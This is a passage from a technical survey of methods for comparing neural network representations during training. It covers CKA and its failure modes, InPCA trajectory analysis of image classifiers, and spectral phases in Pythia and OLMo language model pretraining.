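Before CKA, researchers mostly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units in two layers that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair, and so on. CCA gives PC1 no more weight than a direction along which the activations hardly vary. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* tested the measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random seed, by checking whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with the CCA methods. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, though.

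### A residual network and a vision transformer

In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) followed two image architectures, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, through unusually long training. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches and processes them in 12 blocks, where every patch can draw on information from every other. The main runs used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lasted 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They continued long after both networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly.

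For each layer, Sharon and Dar computed CKA between every pair of about 1,100 checkpoints on 2,048 test images. In the map of these values, a bright square on the diagonal marks a period in which the layer's arrangement of the images hardly changed, and the edge between two squares marks a quick change.

They relate the squares to three phases of training. The network first learns general features, then memorizes atypical or mislabelled images, and finally keeps changing although it already fits the training data. In the vision transformer, blocks 4 to 12 showed clear squares that matched these phases, and the layers changed at the same time. In ResNet-18, the squares were fainter, and only some layers, such as the first convolution and the last stage, matched the phases.

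The match between the CKA maps and the training phases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sharon and Dar placed the start of memorization by hand with the help of those maps, so some agreement there is built in. They dated the final phase independently of the maps, from the epoch when training error falls below 0.001. The synchrony of the transformer's layers is a more solid result because it does not depend on where the phases begin and end. Sharon and Dar judged the sharpness of the squares by eye, on a logarithmic time axis where epochs 4 to 40 take up as much space as epochs 400 to 4,000.

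The squares in the maps were also sharper when the networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with Adam. Both are optimizers, rules that turn errors into weight changes. SGD changes all weights in proportion to their gradients, while Adam rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. A comparison of architectures therefore has to keep the optimizer fixed.

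After ResNet-18 fitted its training data under Adam, its first layer became more similar to a randomly initialized layer than to its own state at the epochs with the lowest test error. This did not happen with SGD or in the vision transformer. The effect also disappeared in narrower ResNets, and when Sharon and Dar changed a setting to effectively switch off Adam's rescaling.

### A second measure, based on decisions

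CKA doesn't measure how a network uses its representations, so Sharon and Dar added a measure based on the task. At each checkpoint they froze the network and trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from one layer's activations. They then picked 500 triples of training images and sampled 2,500 artificial images from the plane through each triple in the space of all possible images. The similarity of two checkpoints is the share of these 1.25 million artificial images on which their classifiers agree.

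This measure confirmed that the first layer of the ResNet moved back towards its random state, but by the end of training the layer could differ from that state again. The scores also covered a wider range than CKA scores, so a layer that seems almost constant under CKA may still be changing in ways that matter for the task. The measure is noisy, because two classifiers can disagree through chance differences in their training, and most of the sampled points are mixtures that don't resemble real photographs.

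Sharon and Dar also counted how many separate regions the classifiers' decisions formed on the planes. In the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the number rose in the deeper layers during memorization and then levelled off. In ResNet-18, it hardly changed on the same images but rose on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The number therefore depends on the data, and apparently on the architecture too.

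### Skip connections

Sharon and Dar attribute the transformer's synchrony to skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and so carry early representations forward. This explanation is incomplete, because ResNet-18 also has skip connections. Testing it would require training the same transformer with and without skip connections.

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, made that kind of comparison on a large scale, though with a different measure. They trained 2,268 configurations of small networks on an artificial regression task, with three seeds each, and tracked how many directions the activations occupied. In a pool of 4,084 runs that included extra networks with skip connections, activations collapsed to nearly one direction in 43.6% of plain networks and 8.5% of networks with skip connections. In a smaller test of nine-block vision transformers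 on CIFAR-10, two of the eight without skip connections collapsed, and none with them did.

In the three-seed grid, every collapsed network had already collapsed at the first recorded epoch, one training step after initialization. Skip connections thus changed where training started, so this result is not evidence about the timing that Sharon and Dar observed. Half the grid began with rank-one weights, which raised the collapse rate from 29.3% to 54.4%.

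Collapse also makes CKA less informative. If each layer's activations vary along only one direction, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two layers' first principal components, so it can be high even if neither layer represents much about the images.

### When separately trained networks come to agree

Sharon and Dar's maps compare each network only with itself at earlier points in training, so they don't show whether the ResNet and the transformer arrange images in the same way. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compares separately trained networks with one another, mainly ResNets and VGGs (an older convolutional design without skip connections). During training, it mainly measures the correlation between two layers after Procrustes rotation, using images held out from the fit.

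On both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch, while accuracy was still well below its final level. Agreement also appeared early in vision transformers, the Pythia language models and networks trained without labels. Agreement was highest in the first layers and fell with depth. When the architectures differed, layers at similar relative depths matched best.

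Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input data and architectural biases drive the agreement, rather than the final solution to the task. The early timing alone does not establish this, because one epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labelled images, enough for the labels to shape the representations, and they did not measure when within the epoch the agreement arose. The networks trained without labels also agreed early, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

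The study also helps show which differences a comparison should ignore. Allowing stretching and shearing as well as rotation improved the match only modestly, so two training runs of one architecture differ mostly by a rotation, which CKA ignores.

In convolutional networks, though, even individual units partly corresponded. Kapoor and colleagues matched units one to one, then randomly rotated one network's representation and matched them again. In ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. In vision transformers, the rotation made no detectable difference. The architectures probably differ because these convolutional networks set negative activations to zero, while the transformers use a smoother function that lets some negative values through. The only rotations or reflections that keep every non-negative vector non-negative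 are reorderings of the units, so the convolutional networks' axes are not arbitrary. Neither CKA nor Procrustes detects this difference between the architectures.

### Traces of earlier training

Networks that agree early can still retain effects of how they were trained. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested this with pairs of small convolutional networks that started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

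Mutlu counted two networks as matched at the first checkpoint where both had at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The history score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so 0 means perfect agreement.

| Condition | Pairs | Mean history score |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with matched accuracy | 16 of 20 | 0.139 |
| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 |
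| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits as the two tasks, matched accuracy | 5 | 0.162 |
| After 50,000 updates at a lower learning rate | 5 | 0.155 |
| Same, with units that let negative values through weakly | 5 | 0.115 |

The difference did not fade over 50,000 updates. It appeared to grow, but this is uncertain because there were only five pairs and the p-value was 0.06. The rotated digits show that the effect does not require the two tasks to have different labels. Changing the units lowered the score in all five pairs, but this was not statistically significant either.

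Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the frozen representations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the average accuracy difference between partners was only 0.09 points, so both networks represented the digits about equally well. However, the term "behavioral convergence" somewhat overstates how similarly the partners behaved. After 10,000 shared updates, each network misclassified about 1.5% of the test images, but partners disagreed on 2.7%, so they mostly made different mistakes.

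Mutlu reports no baseline pairs of networks that learn the tasks in the same order but see the images within each task in a different sequence. Such pairs might also have a history score above zero, so it's unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from task order and how much from chance in training. Whatever the cause, a CKA gap of this size can arise within a single architecture, so researchers need to compare several runs of each architecture before they attribute a gap to the design.

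### A few images or a few directions

A handful of images can make CKA high. Earlier work had found that in very deep or wide networks, long stretches of consecutive layers have almost identical representations according to CKA. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced this to a small group of images with very large activations. These images all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed.

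Removing the 10% of images with the largest projections on PC1 eliminated the block of similar layers in all three networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested this way. In one network, removing 1% was enough. The blocks appeared early in training, but the images responsible for them kept changing. Sharon and Dar's maps compare checkpoints rather than layers, so the squares in them may have a different cause. Recomputing the maps without the most extreme images would show whether those images cause the squares.

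Outliers can also make CKA too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how CKA between a layer and a copy of it changes when some of the copy's points move far away. Suppose 10,000 images have vectors of equal length, spread evenly over ten directions. As one image in the copy moves further away, CKA falls towards √10 / 10,000, or about 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 do not move. In a real network, the single image had to move very far to have this effect. Moving a whole class also drove CKA towards zero, even though the same linear classifier could still classify both versions with over 90% accuracy.

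Davari and colleagues then trained a network to keep its outputs while making its layer-by-layer CKA map look like a Christmas tree, a sword or another chosen picture. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original 85.9%. In a related experiment, they trained a network to raise the similarity between all layers, and a PCA plot showed that training had pushed part of one class far from everything else. Ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular CKA result, so these experiments show that CKA can mislead but don't measure how often it does. But the blue and white backgrounds show that a few images can dominate the score without anyone intending it.

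The weighting by variance hides differences in low-variance components. If two layers share a component with 90% of the variance, and the remaining 10% lies along a single direction that is unrelated in the two layers, CKA is still 0.81 / 0.82, or 0.99. Davari and colleagues cite experiments by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance components clearly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the representation but barely changed CKA.

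Small probe sets also inflate the score. For two layers of p units with random, unrelated activations, CKA on n images is about p / (n + p). With 512 images, that is 0.5 for layers of 512 units and 0.99 for layers of 65,536 units, which is how many activations 64 filters produce on a 32-by-32 image. Real activations vary along far fewer independent directions than random ones, so the inflation is usually smaller. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version that can range from −1 to 1.

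The formula Sharon and Dar give has no such correction, and they averaged scores over batches of 512 images. The bias is unlikely to have created the squares, since it should raise all the entries in one layer's map by similar amounts. But it makes comparing score levels between layers of different sizes risky.

### Choosing a measure

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks, using cases where the correct answer was at least partly known. Two of its six tests checked whether networks with more similar representations also had more similar accuracy or predictions. Three checked whether a measure could tell apart groups of networks whose training differed in the labels, the misleading shortcuts in the data, or how much the images or text were altered. The last checked whether layers further apart in a network scored as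 less similar.

No measure ranked first for all three types of network. CKA ranked first for language networks, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of nearest neighbours that each item has in the two representations, was the best overall for image networks. Because it depends only on neighbours, one image far from the rest can't dominate the score.

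The overall ranking of similarity measures is a poor guide to how they perform in any single case. For ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the correlation with distance between layers was 0.87 for CKA and only 0.55 for Jaccard similarity. Both measures perfectly separated networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. Jaccard similarity correlated slightly better with differences in predictions (0.36 against 0.30 for CKA), but both correlations are weak.

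Klabunde and colleagues compared networks that had finished training, and they used only the last hidden layer except in the test of distance between layers. Their benchmark therefore offers only indirect guidance for maps of how a layer changes from checkpoint to checkpoint.

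## Image architectures compared by their predictions at 151,407 checkpoints

Hidden layers are hard to compare across networks because their units have no common order and their widths differ. Predictions avoid both problems when two image classifiers sort the same images into the same ten classes. Each network produces a table with one row of ten probabilities per image, and the third column stands for "bird" in both, so researchers can compare the tables directly, without rotating, matching or padding them.

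In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared training runs by their predictions. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10 and saved each about 70 times, which gave 151,407 checkpoints. Each checkpoint's predictions for the 50,000 training images form one point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, because each image has ten class probabilities and nine of them determine the tenth.

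The networks came from six architectures:

| Architecture | Weights | Median test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (no filters; each unit receives input from the whole layer below) | 3.8 million | 39.7% |
| AllCNN (plain convolutional) | 0.4 million | 15.4% |
| Small ResNet | 0.3 million | 17.6% |
| Large ResNet | 43.9 million | 9.6% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional, with large filters) | 0.6 million | 11.7% |
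| Vision transformer | 9.5 million | 32.7% |

Within each architecture, Mao and colleagues varied the optimizer, the batch size (the number of images per weight update), weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) and the seed. They started with 3,120 configurations and dropped about a quarter because of numerical errors during training. Vision transformers and large ResNets lost the most configurations.

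### The distance between two checkpoints

For one image, let p and q be the probabilities that two checkpoints give to the classes. Their overlap is the sum over classes of √(p(c) q(c)). It is 1 for identical predictions and 0 for predictions with no class in common. The Bhattacharyya distance is the negative logarithm of the overlap, averaged over the N images:

d_B(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

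With two classes, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have an overlap of 0.89 and a distance of 0.11, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an overlap of 0.6 and a distance of 0.51. If Q is the table of true labels, the overlap is the square root of the probability on the correct class, so the distance to Q is half the cross-entropy loss that training minimizes.

The logarithm keeps the distance informative when there are many images. Some other distances between probability distributions multiply the overlaps of all the images. If two checkpoints have an overlap of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the product is about 10⁻²¹⁸. An overlap of 0.9 gives an even smaller product, so both pairs of checkpoints count as maximally different. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.105 for the second. Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018) described this saturation in *Visualizing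 probabilistic models* and proposed a logarithmic distance to avoid it, along with a plotting method based on that distance.

### Comparing fast and slow learners

Comparing networks epoch by epoch would mostly measure how fast they learn. Mao and colleagues therefore replace the epoch with a quantity they call progress, which depends on two reference points. At "ignorance", every class has probability 0.1 for every image, and networks usually start near it. At "truth", the right class always has probability 1.

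The square roots of an image's ten probabilities form a vector of length 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. Each image's prediction is therefore a point on a sphere, and the shortest path from ignorance to truth is an arc. If every image's prediction moves along its arc at the same rate, the whole table of predictions follows the shortest path. A checkpoint's progress is the position, from 0 to 1, of the nearest point on this path.

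Mao and colleagues then interpolate between saved checkpoints to estimate each network's predictions at evenly spaced values of progress. The distance between two training trajectories τ and τ′ is the average distance at equal progress:

d(τ, τ′) = ∫₀¹ d_B(P_s, P′_s) ds

A network that passes through the same predictions as another in half the time is at distance zero from it.

Progress differs from accuracy, since a network that was completely confident in every answer would have progress 1 even if 60% of its answers were wrong. The difference mattered little in practice, because progress tracked training error closely (R² = 0.95) and test error fairly closely (R² = 0.88). Mao and colleagues expect that matching checkpoints by training error would have led to similar conclusions.

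In the ImageNet runs, an untrained ResNet-50 was 0.91 times as far from ignorance as the truth is, because the stored averages in its batch normalization layers still had their default values. Passing a few batches of images through the network corrects this, but the runs had already finished, so Mao and colleagues left the first checkpoint out of the ImageNet plots.

### InPCA and its negative axes

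PCA coordinates can be computed from an item-by-item matrix alone, as the first section showed. Intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), the method of Quinn and colleagues, does this with checkpoints as the items. It double-centres the matrix of Bhattacharyya distances between all checkpoints and multiplies it by −½. It then finds the eigenvectors of the result and scales them as PCA does, but using the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

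In ordinary PCA no eigenvalue is negative. In InPCA some are, because no arrangement of points in ordinary space has these distances. Take three predictions for one image with two classes: A is (0.99, 0.01), B is (0.01, 0.99) and M is (0.5, 0.5). The distance from A to B is 1.614, and M is 0.256 from each of them. InPCA treats these numbers as squared lengths. In ordinary space, the best that a point equally far from A and B can do is to sit at their midpoint, at a squared length of 1.614 / 4 = 0.404 from each. M is closer than that. InPCA makes room for it with a second axis, along which squared differences are subtracted instead of added:

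0.404 − 0.148 = 0.256

In the plot, A and B lie at −0.635 and 0.635 on the first axis, and M lies between them on that axis but at 0.384 on the second. M looks further from A and B than their midpoint does, but it is actually closer.

This means that items far apart in the plot can be close together in the full space, which cannot happen in an ordinary PCA plot. In the CIFAR-10 plot of the training images, the second axis is negative. Many well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from the truth in this plot, although their Bhattacharyya distance from it is below 0.2.

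### How few dimensions the trajectories need

Mao and colleagues measure the quality of an InPCA picture by its explained stress. For the first d axes, with λ for the eigenvalues, it is

1 − √(Σₖ>d λₖ² / Σₖ λₖ²)

| Predictions on | Checkpoints | Three axes | Fifty axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 151,407 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 151,407 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 792 | 84% | 96% |

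These percentages are not comparable with explained variance, because squaring the eigenvalues makes small ones count for very little. If one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1 each, the first axis explains 50% of the variance, but its explained stress is 90%. The ImageNet figure is also not directly comparable with the other two, since it comes from only three architectures and 13 training runs.

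Even so, three axes are very few for 450,000 dimensions. On the shortest path, every image would improve at the same rate. The networks left this path in the middle of training and came back towards it at the end. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late.

They tested a simple account of the three axes by building an InPCA picture from just four points: ignorance, truth, the average of networks at about 20% progress, and the average at about 80%. After they removed checkpoints far from the main group, the new axes preserved the distances between the rest about as well as axes computed from all the data. This fits the idea that the architectures learn the same easy images first and the same hard images last.

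### Architecture as the main difference

To find out what separates the trajectories, Mao and colleagues computed the trajectory distance between every pair of configurations, averaged over seeds. They then grouped the configurations by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. The configurations clustered mainly by architecture. The convolutional designs, including the ResNets and ConvMixer, formed one large group, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers together formed another.

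The small and large ResNets followed similar trajectories, but the large one made more progress with the same number of weight updates. Comparing them at equal epochs would have made the two networks look different throughout training.

The optimizer had the second-largest effect. Convolutional networks trained with Adam resembled one another more than they resembled those trained with SGD. Weight decay and augmentation usually made little difference on the training images. On the test images, fully connected networks and vision transformers trained with augmentation formed separate branches from those trained without it, while convolutional networks changed little. Convolutional filters already respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, so these networks may have gained less from random crops.

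Mao and colleagues also trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, to estimate the distance between two configurations from their settings and their distances to the shortest path. They then ran a permutation test, shuffling one input at a time and measuring how much the estimates worsened. Architecture mattered most, followed by batch size and optimizer (p < 10⁻⁶). The ranking was similar on test images.

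Both results use the full distances between trajectories, so they don't depend on the three-dimensional plot. They also hold despite differences between seeds. The median distance between a checkpoint and the average of its configuration's seeds at the same progress was about 0.05, compared with about 0.15 between two different configurations. In a plot with one point for each seed's whole trajectory, the points still grouped in line with the clustering. The finest branches of the clustering are less reliable, because the distances between configurations there are close to those between seeds.

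The ranking of factors depends on how widely each one varied. A fully connected network differs greatly from a ResNet, but two of the three optimizers were versions of SGD, and the learning rate increased with the batch size instead of varying independently. A study with six kinds of ResNet and a wider choice of optimizers might rank the factors differently. The clustering also included only networks that reached zero training error, and this selection is why all its trajectories end close to the truth.

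On ImageNet, the two ResNets again followed similar paths, and the vision transformer followed a different one. This comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the ResNets trained for 40 epochs with SGD, while the transformer trained for 200 epochs with a variant of Adam and much heavier augmentation. The CIFAR-10 runs are better evidence because each architecture was trained with both SGD and Adam.

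### What ordinary PCA did to the same data

Mao and colleagues also applied standard PCA to the probabilities. The first three components captured 91% of the variance on the training images and 86% on the test images, but the plot misrepresented the trajectories. Architectures whose trajectories are close in Bhattacharyya distance looked clearly different. The shortest path, which is far from all the trajectories, no longer looked far away. A cloud of checkpoints that had strayed from the main group was not visible.

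PCA worked as designed. It preserves ordinary distances between probabilities, which differ greatly from Bhattacharyya distances when probabilities are small. With two classes, changing a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 covers almost the same ordinary distance as changing it from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the second change covers about 80 times the Bhattacharyya distance. Late in training most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so ordinary PCA shrinks the remaining differences between networks. A high explained variance shows that a plot preserves the distances PCA was given, but the researcher still has to decide whether those are the right distances to use.

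### Linear models and the source of the low dimension

Low dimension alone is weak evidence of shared learning, because even a random walk has most of its variance in a few components, and because these networks start near one point and the successful ones end near another. Mao and colleagues varied the starting point by training AllCNN networks on random labels before training them on the true ones. Most of the networks rejoined the usual trajectories within about three epochs, and three axes had more than 87% explained stress. Training on the random labels was also low-dimensional, so low dimension does not require learnable labels.

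In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs. They trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, using either raw pixels or the output of fixed filters. These classifiers could not fit the training data perfectly, but their predictions moved through a region similar to the deep networks'. Two InPCA axes had an explained stress of about 71% for all models together. Axes computed from only the linear models did almost as well for the full collection, but less well for the deep networks alone.

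Linear models are simple enough to analyse exactly. The analysis uses linear regression, where the model predicts a number and training reduces the squared error. Let r_t be the list of errors on the n training items after t steps, α the learning rate, and X the table of inputs. Gradient descent gives

r_{t+1} = (I − αK) r_t, with K = XXᵀ / n

Each step multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector of K by 1 − αλᵢ, where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. In many real datasets the eigenvalues fall off steeply. Suppose they are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, each smaller than the last by a factor of e, and α is 0.5. After 20 steps, the shares of the original error left along the five directions are about 0.000001, 0.02, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.83. The model has learned the first two directions and has hardly started on the fifth, so its trajectory occupies only a few of the space's many dimensions.

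Mao and colleagues found that three quantities control the dimension:

- The decay rate of K's eigenvalues. Steep decay leaves many directions almost untouched during a short run.
- The scale of the true weights relative to the initial ones. If the initial weights are small, all runs start with nearly the same predictions, and the path to the labels dominates the variance. Larger initial weights spread the runs over more dimensions.
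- The number of training steps. Longer training reaches weaker directions, and the variation that comes from initialization then takes up more of them.

The three interact, so simple rules such as "steeper decay means fewer dimensions" don't always hold. When the true weights were at least about nine times the scale of the initial ones, a connected range of settings needed fewer than three dimensions to explain 95% of the variance. With small initial weights, even data whose eigenvalues decayed slowly could give a low dimension after long training, because all the runs fitted the labels well. In the first study, deep networks that started near ignorance and trained on artificial data also followed low-dimensional paths, whether or not the input eigenvalues decayed steeply.

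The analysis extends to kernel machines, which behave like linear models with a different matrix K. If each architecture acts like its own K, the combined trajectories stay low-dimensional as long as the eigenvalues of every K fall quickly. Deep networks don't keep a fixed K as they train, so this is an explanation by analogy. The analysis also uses squared error and ordinary PCA, while the experiments used classification and InPCA.

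"Low-dimensional" has no agreed threshold. The first study described the networks that began with random labels as "effectively low-dimensional", but the follow-up cites the same experiment as a case where the trajectories were not low-dimensional.

On this account, the architectures may appear to train along the same few dimensions mostly because they share images, labels and a starting point. The differences that remain when they are compared at equal progress are more informative about architecture.

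### From predictions to representations

Networks with the same outputs can still have different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compute a vector for the input and a vector for each label, then turn their dot products into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, an invertible linear map connects their representations. The paper proves that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee such a map, even approximately.

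Their proof rearranges the labels, so that the images of trucks might lie between those of cars and ships in one model and between those of cars and horses in another. Each image is equally close to its own label's vector in both models, so the models differ mainly in the small probabilities they give to wrong labels. Making the label vectors longer shrinks those probabilities towards zero. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 when a linear map connects them, stayed at 0.001 or below. The Bhattacharyya distance is never more than half the KL divergence, so it also approaches zero.

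Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This example is less extreme than the proof because the networks performed equally well but did not make nearly the same predictions (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). Their last representation also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes.

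Better evidence comes from distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities and others to match its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. On an artificial dataset, both kinds of student reached 99.9% accuracy, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 when they matched probabilities and 0.999 when they matched logits. On pictures of birds, students trained to match probabilities classified the species well, but a linear classifier predicted attributes such as crest colour from their representations barely better than chance. It could predict these attributes from the teacher's representations.

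Matching logits works better because logits keep the differences between very small probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small enough logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, so researchers who save predictions at each checkpoint would benefit from saving the logits too. The guarantee covers only the last representation, and it requires more labels than that representation has dimensions. Language models with large vocabularies often meet this condition, but CIFAR-10 classifiers usually don't. The fully connected network in the 151,407-checkpoint study had 128 units in its last hidden layer, and its ten logits depend on at most ten weighted sums of those units. Two such networks could have identical logits and still differ freely in the other 118 directions.

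## Pythia and OLMo language models followed through pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Few researchers can afford to repeat it, so most studies of how language models develop rely on checkpoints that others have released. Many of these checkpoints come from two families of transformers, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

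### What the public checkpoints allow

Pythia comes in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). EleutherAI trained each model for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens on the Pile, a collection of English documents. It saved 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step after that. All sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between two sizes at a given step can't be due to the text.

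The original Pythia suite has one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more for each of the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Because each new run changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, the runs show how much chance matters but can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order.

The OLMo-2 runs with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters used about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as the Pythia runs.

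These checkpoints are mainly useful for comparing models of different sizes within one design. EleutherAI trained the larger Pythia models with lower peak learning rates, so even these comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of size. A pattern that appears in both Pythia and OLMo is probably not specific to one training recipe. A difference between the families is hard to interpret because they differ in training text, training length and design details. Both families contain only transformers, so comparing architectures requires other models.

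### How soon a model resembles its final state

A transformer keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds one vector to it from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from an MLP, a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) recorded both vectors in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the last batch of training text as the probe set. They then computed linear CKA between each checkpoint and the final one.

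After 20% of training, the average CKA in the largest of these models was 0.8 for the MLP vectors and 0.7 for the attention vectors. In the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, it was about 0.5. The larger models also approached their final state more steadily. Early layers settled first at every size. The larger models had higher averages because more of their late layers also settled early.

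The learning rates could explain part of this, because smaller weight changes move activations less. A few tokens with extreme activations could also dominate the scores, as a few images did in the ResNets.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weight matrices that write into the residual stream. They measured the effective rank of each matrix, roughly the number of directions it makes substantial use of:

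effective rank = exp(−Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ), with qₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

The σₖ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs along perpendicular directions. Dividing by the number of hidden dimensions makes models of different sizes comparable. In the larger models, this share was slightly higher and levelled off early, while in the smaller ones it kept falling, especially in late layers.

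Diehl Martinez and colleagues labeled layers as early or late settlers and as high or low rank, then correlated the two labels. For attention, the correlation was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. For the MLPs, it was 0.63 in the smallest and 0.11 in the largest. The correlation of 1.00 is weak evidence that low rank slows a layer's settling, because the model has only six layers and the researchers set the thresholds by rule of thumb. They call the link correlational and propose testing it by raising the rank directly.

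Similarity to the final checkpoint always ends at 1, whatever the network has learned. This measure shows when a layer stops changing but little about what the layer does before then.

### Three phases in the spectrum

PCA produces a list of eigenvalues, or spectrum, for each checkpoint without reference to any other. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed it for 15,000 sequences of web text, taking the last layer's vector for the last token of each. They describe the spectrum with two numbers. The first is RankMe, an effective rank for representations:

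RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of variance along component i. If k directions share the variance equally, RankMe is k. The four items from the first section, at length 1, have 64% and 36% of their variance along two components, so their RankMe is 1.92. A single dominant direction lowers RankMe sharply. With 90% of the variance on PC1 and 0.1% on each of 100 other components, RankMe is only 2.2.

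The second number, α-ReQ, is the exponent α in the approximation λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. A larger α means fewer directions hold most of the variance. RankMe can't exceed the number of units, so its level depends on a model's width, while α-ReQ has no such limit.

Training loss fell almost steadily, but the spectrum went through three phases:

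| Phase, with Li and colleagues' name | Spectrum | What happened alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse ("warmup") | Variance quickly concentrates in a few directions | The learning rate was still rising |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | RankMe grows two- to threefold | Predictions came to match short word sequences in the training text |
| Compression ("compression-seeking") | RankMe falls and α-ReQ rises | Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions |

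The three phases appeared in both sizes of OLMo-2 and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers as well as the last. OLMo-2 7B showed further expansion and compression late in its much longer training run, so the number of phases may depend on when training stops.

Li and colleagues measured the match with short sequences by comparing each Pythia model's probabilities with those of a program that counts which tokens followed the longest matching sequence in the training text. The rank correlation peaked near the end of the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved through both expansion and compression. Many things change in sequence during a training run, so the timing of these changes doesn't establish that compression causes factual recall.

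A toy model suggests one possible cause of the phases. It has a linear representation with fewer dimensions than there are classes to predict, and some classes are much more common than others. Training first separates the common classes, then expands the representation, and finally fits the rare classes by reusing directions that are already strong. Li and colleagues saw only a steady expansion when the classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for all of them. The toy model has no attention, so if this explanation is right, other architectures that learn from the same text should go through similar phases.

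### What a spectrum leaves open

Comparing eigenvalues avoids most of the problems with comparing PCA plots, because flipping, swapping or rotating the axes doesn't change the sorted eigenvalues. Researchers can therefore fit PCA to each checkpoint separately and still compare RankMe across checkpoints.

The spectrum also doesn't show which items lie where. Changing the four items from (±0.8, ±0.6) to (±0.6, ±0.8), with the signs kept, leaves RankMe at 1.92 but changes item A's nearest neighbour from B to D. A language model could similarly replace a distinction between nouns and verbs with one between topics without changing its spectrum.

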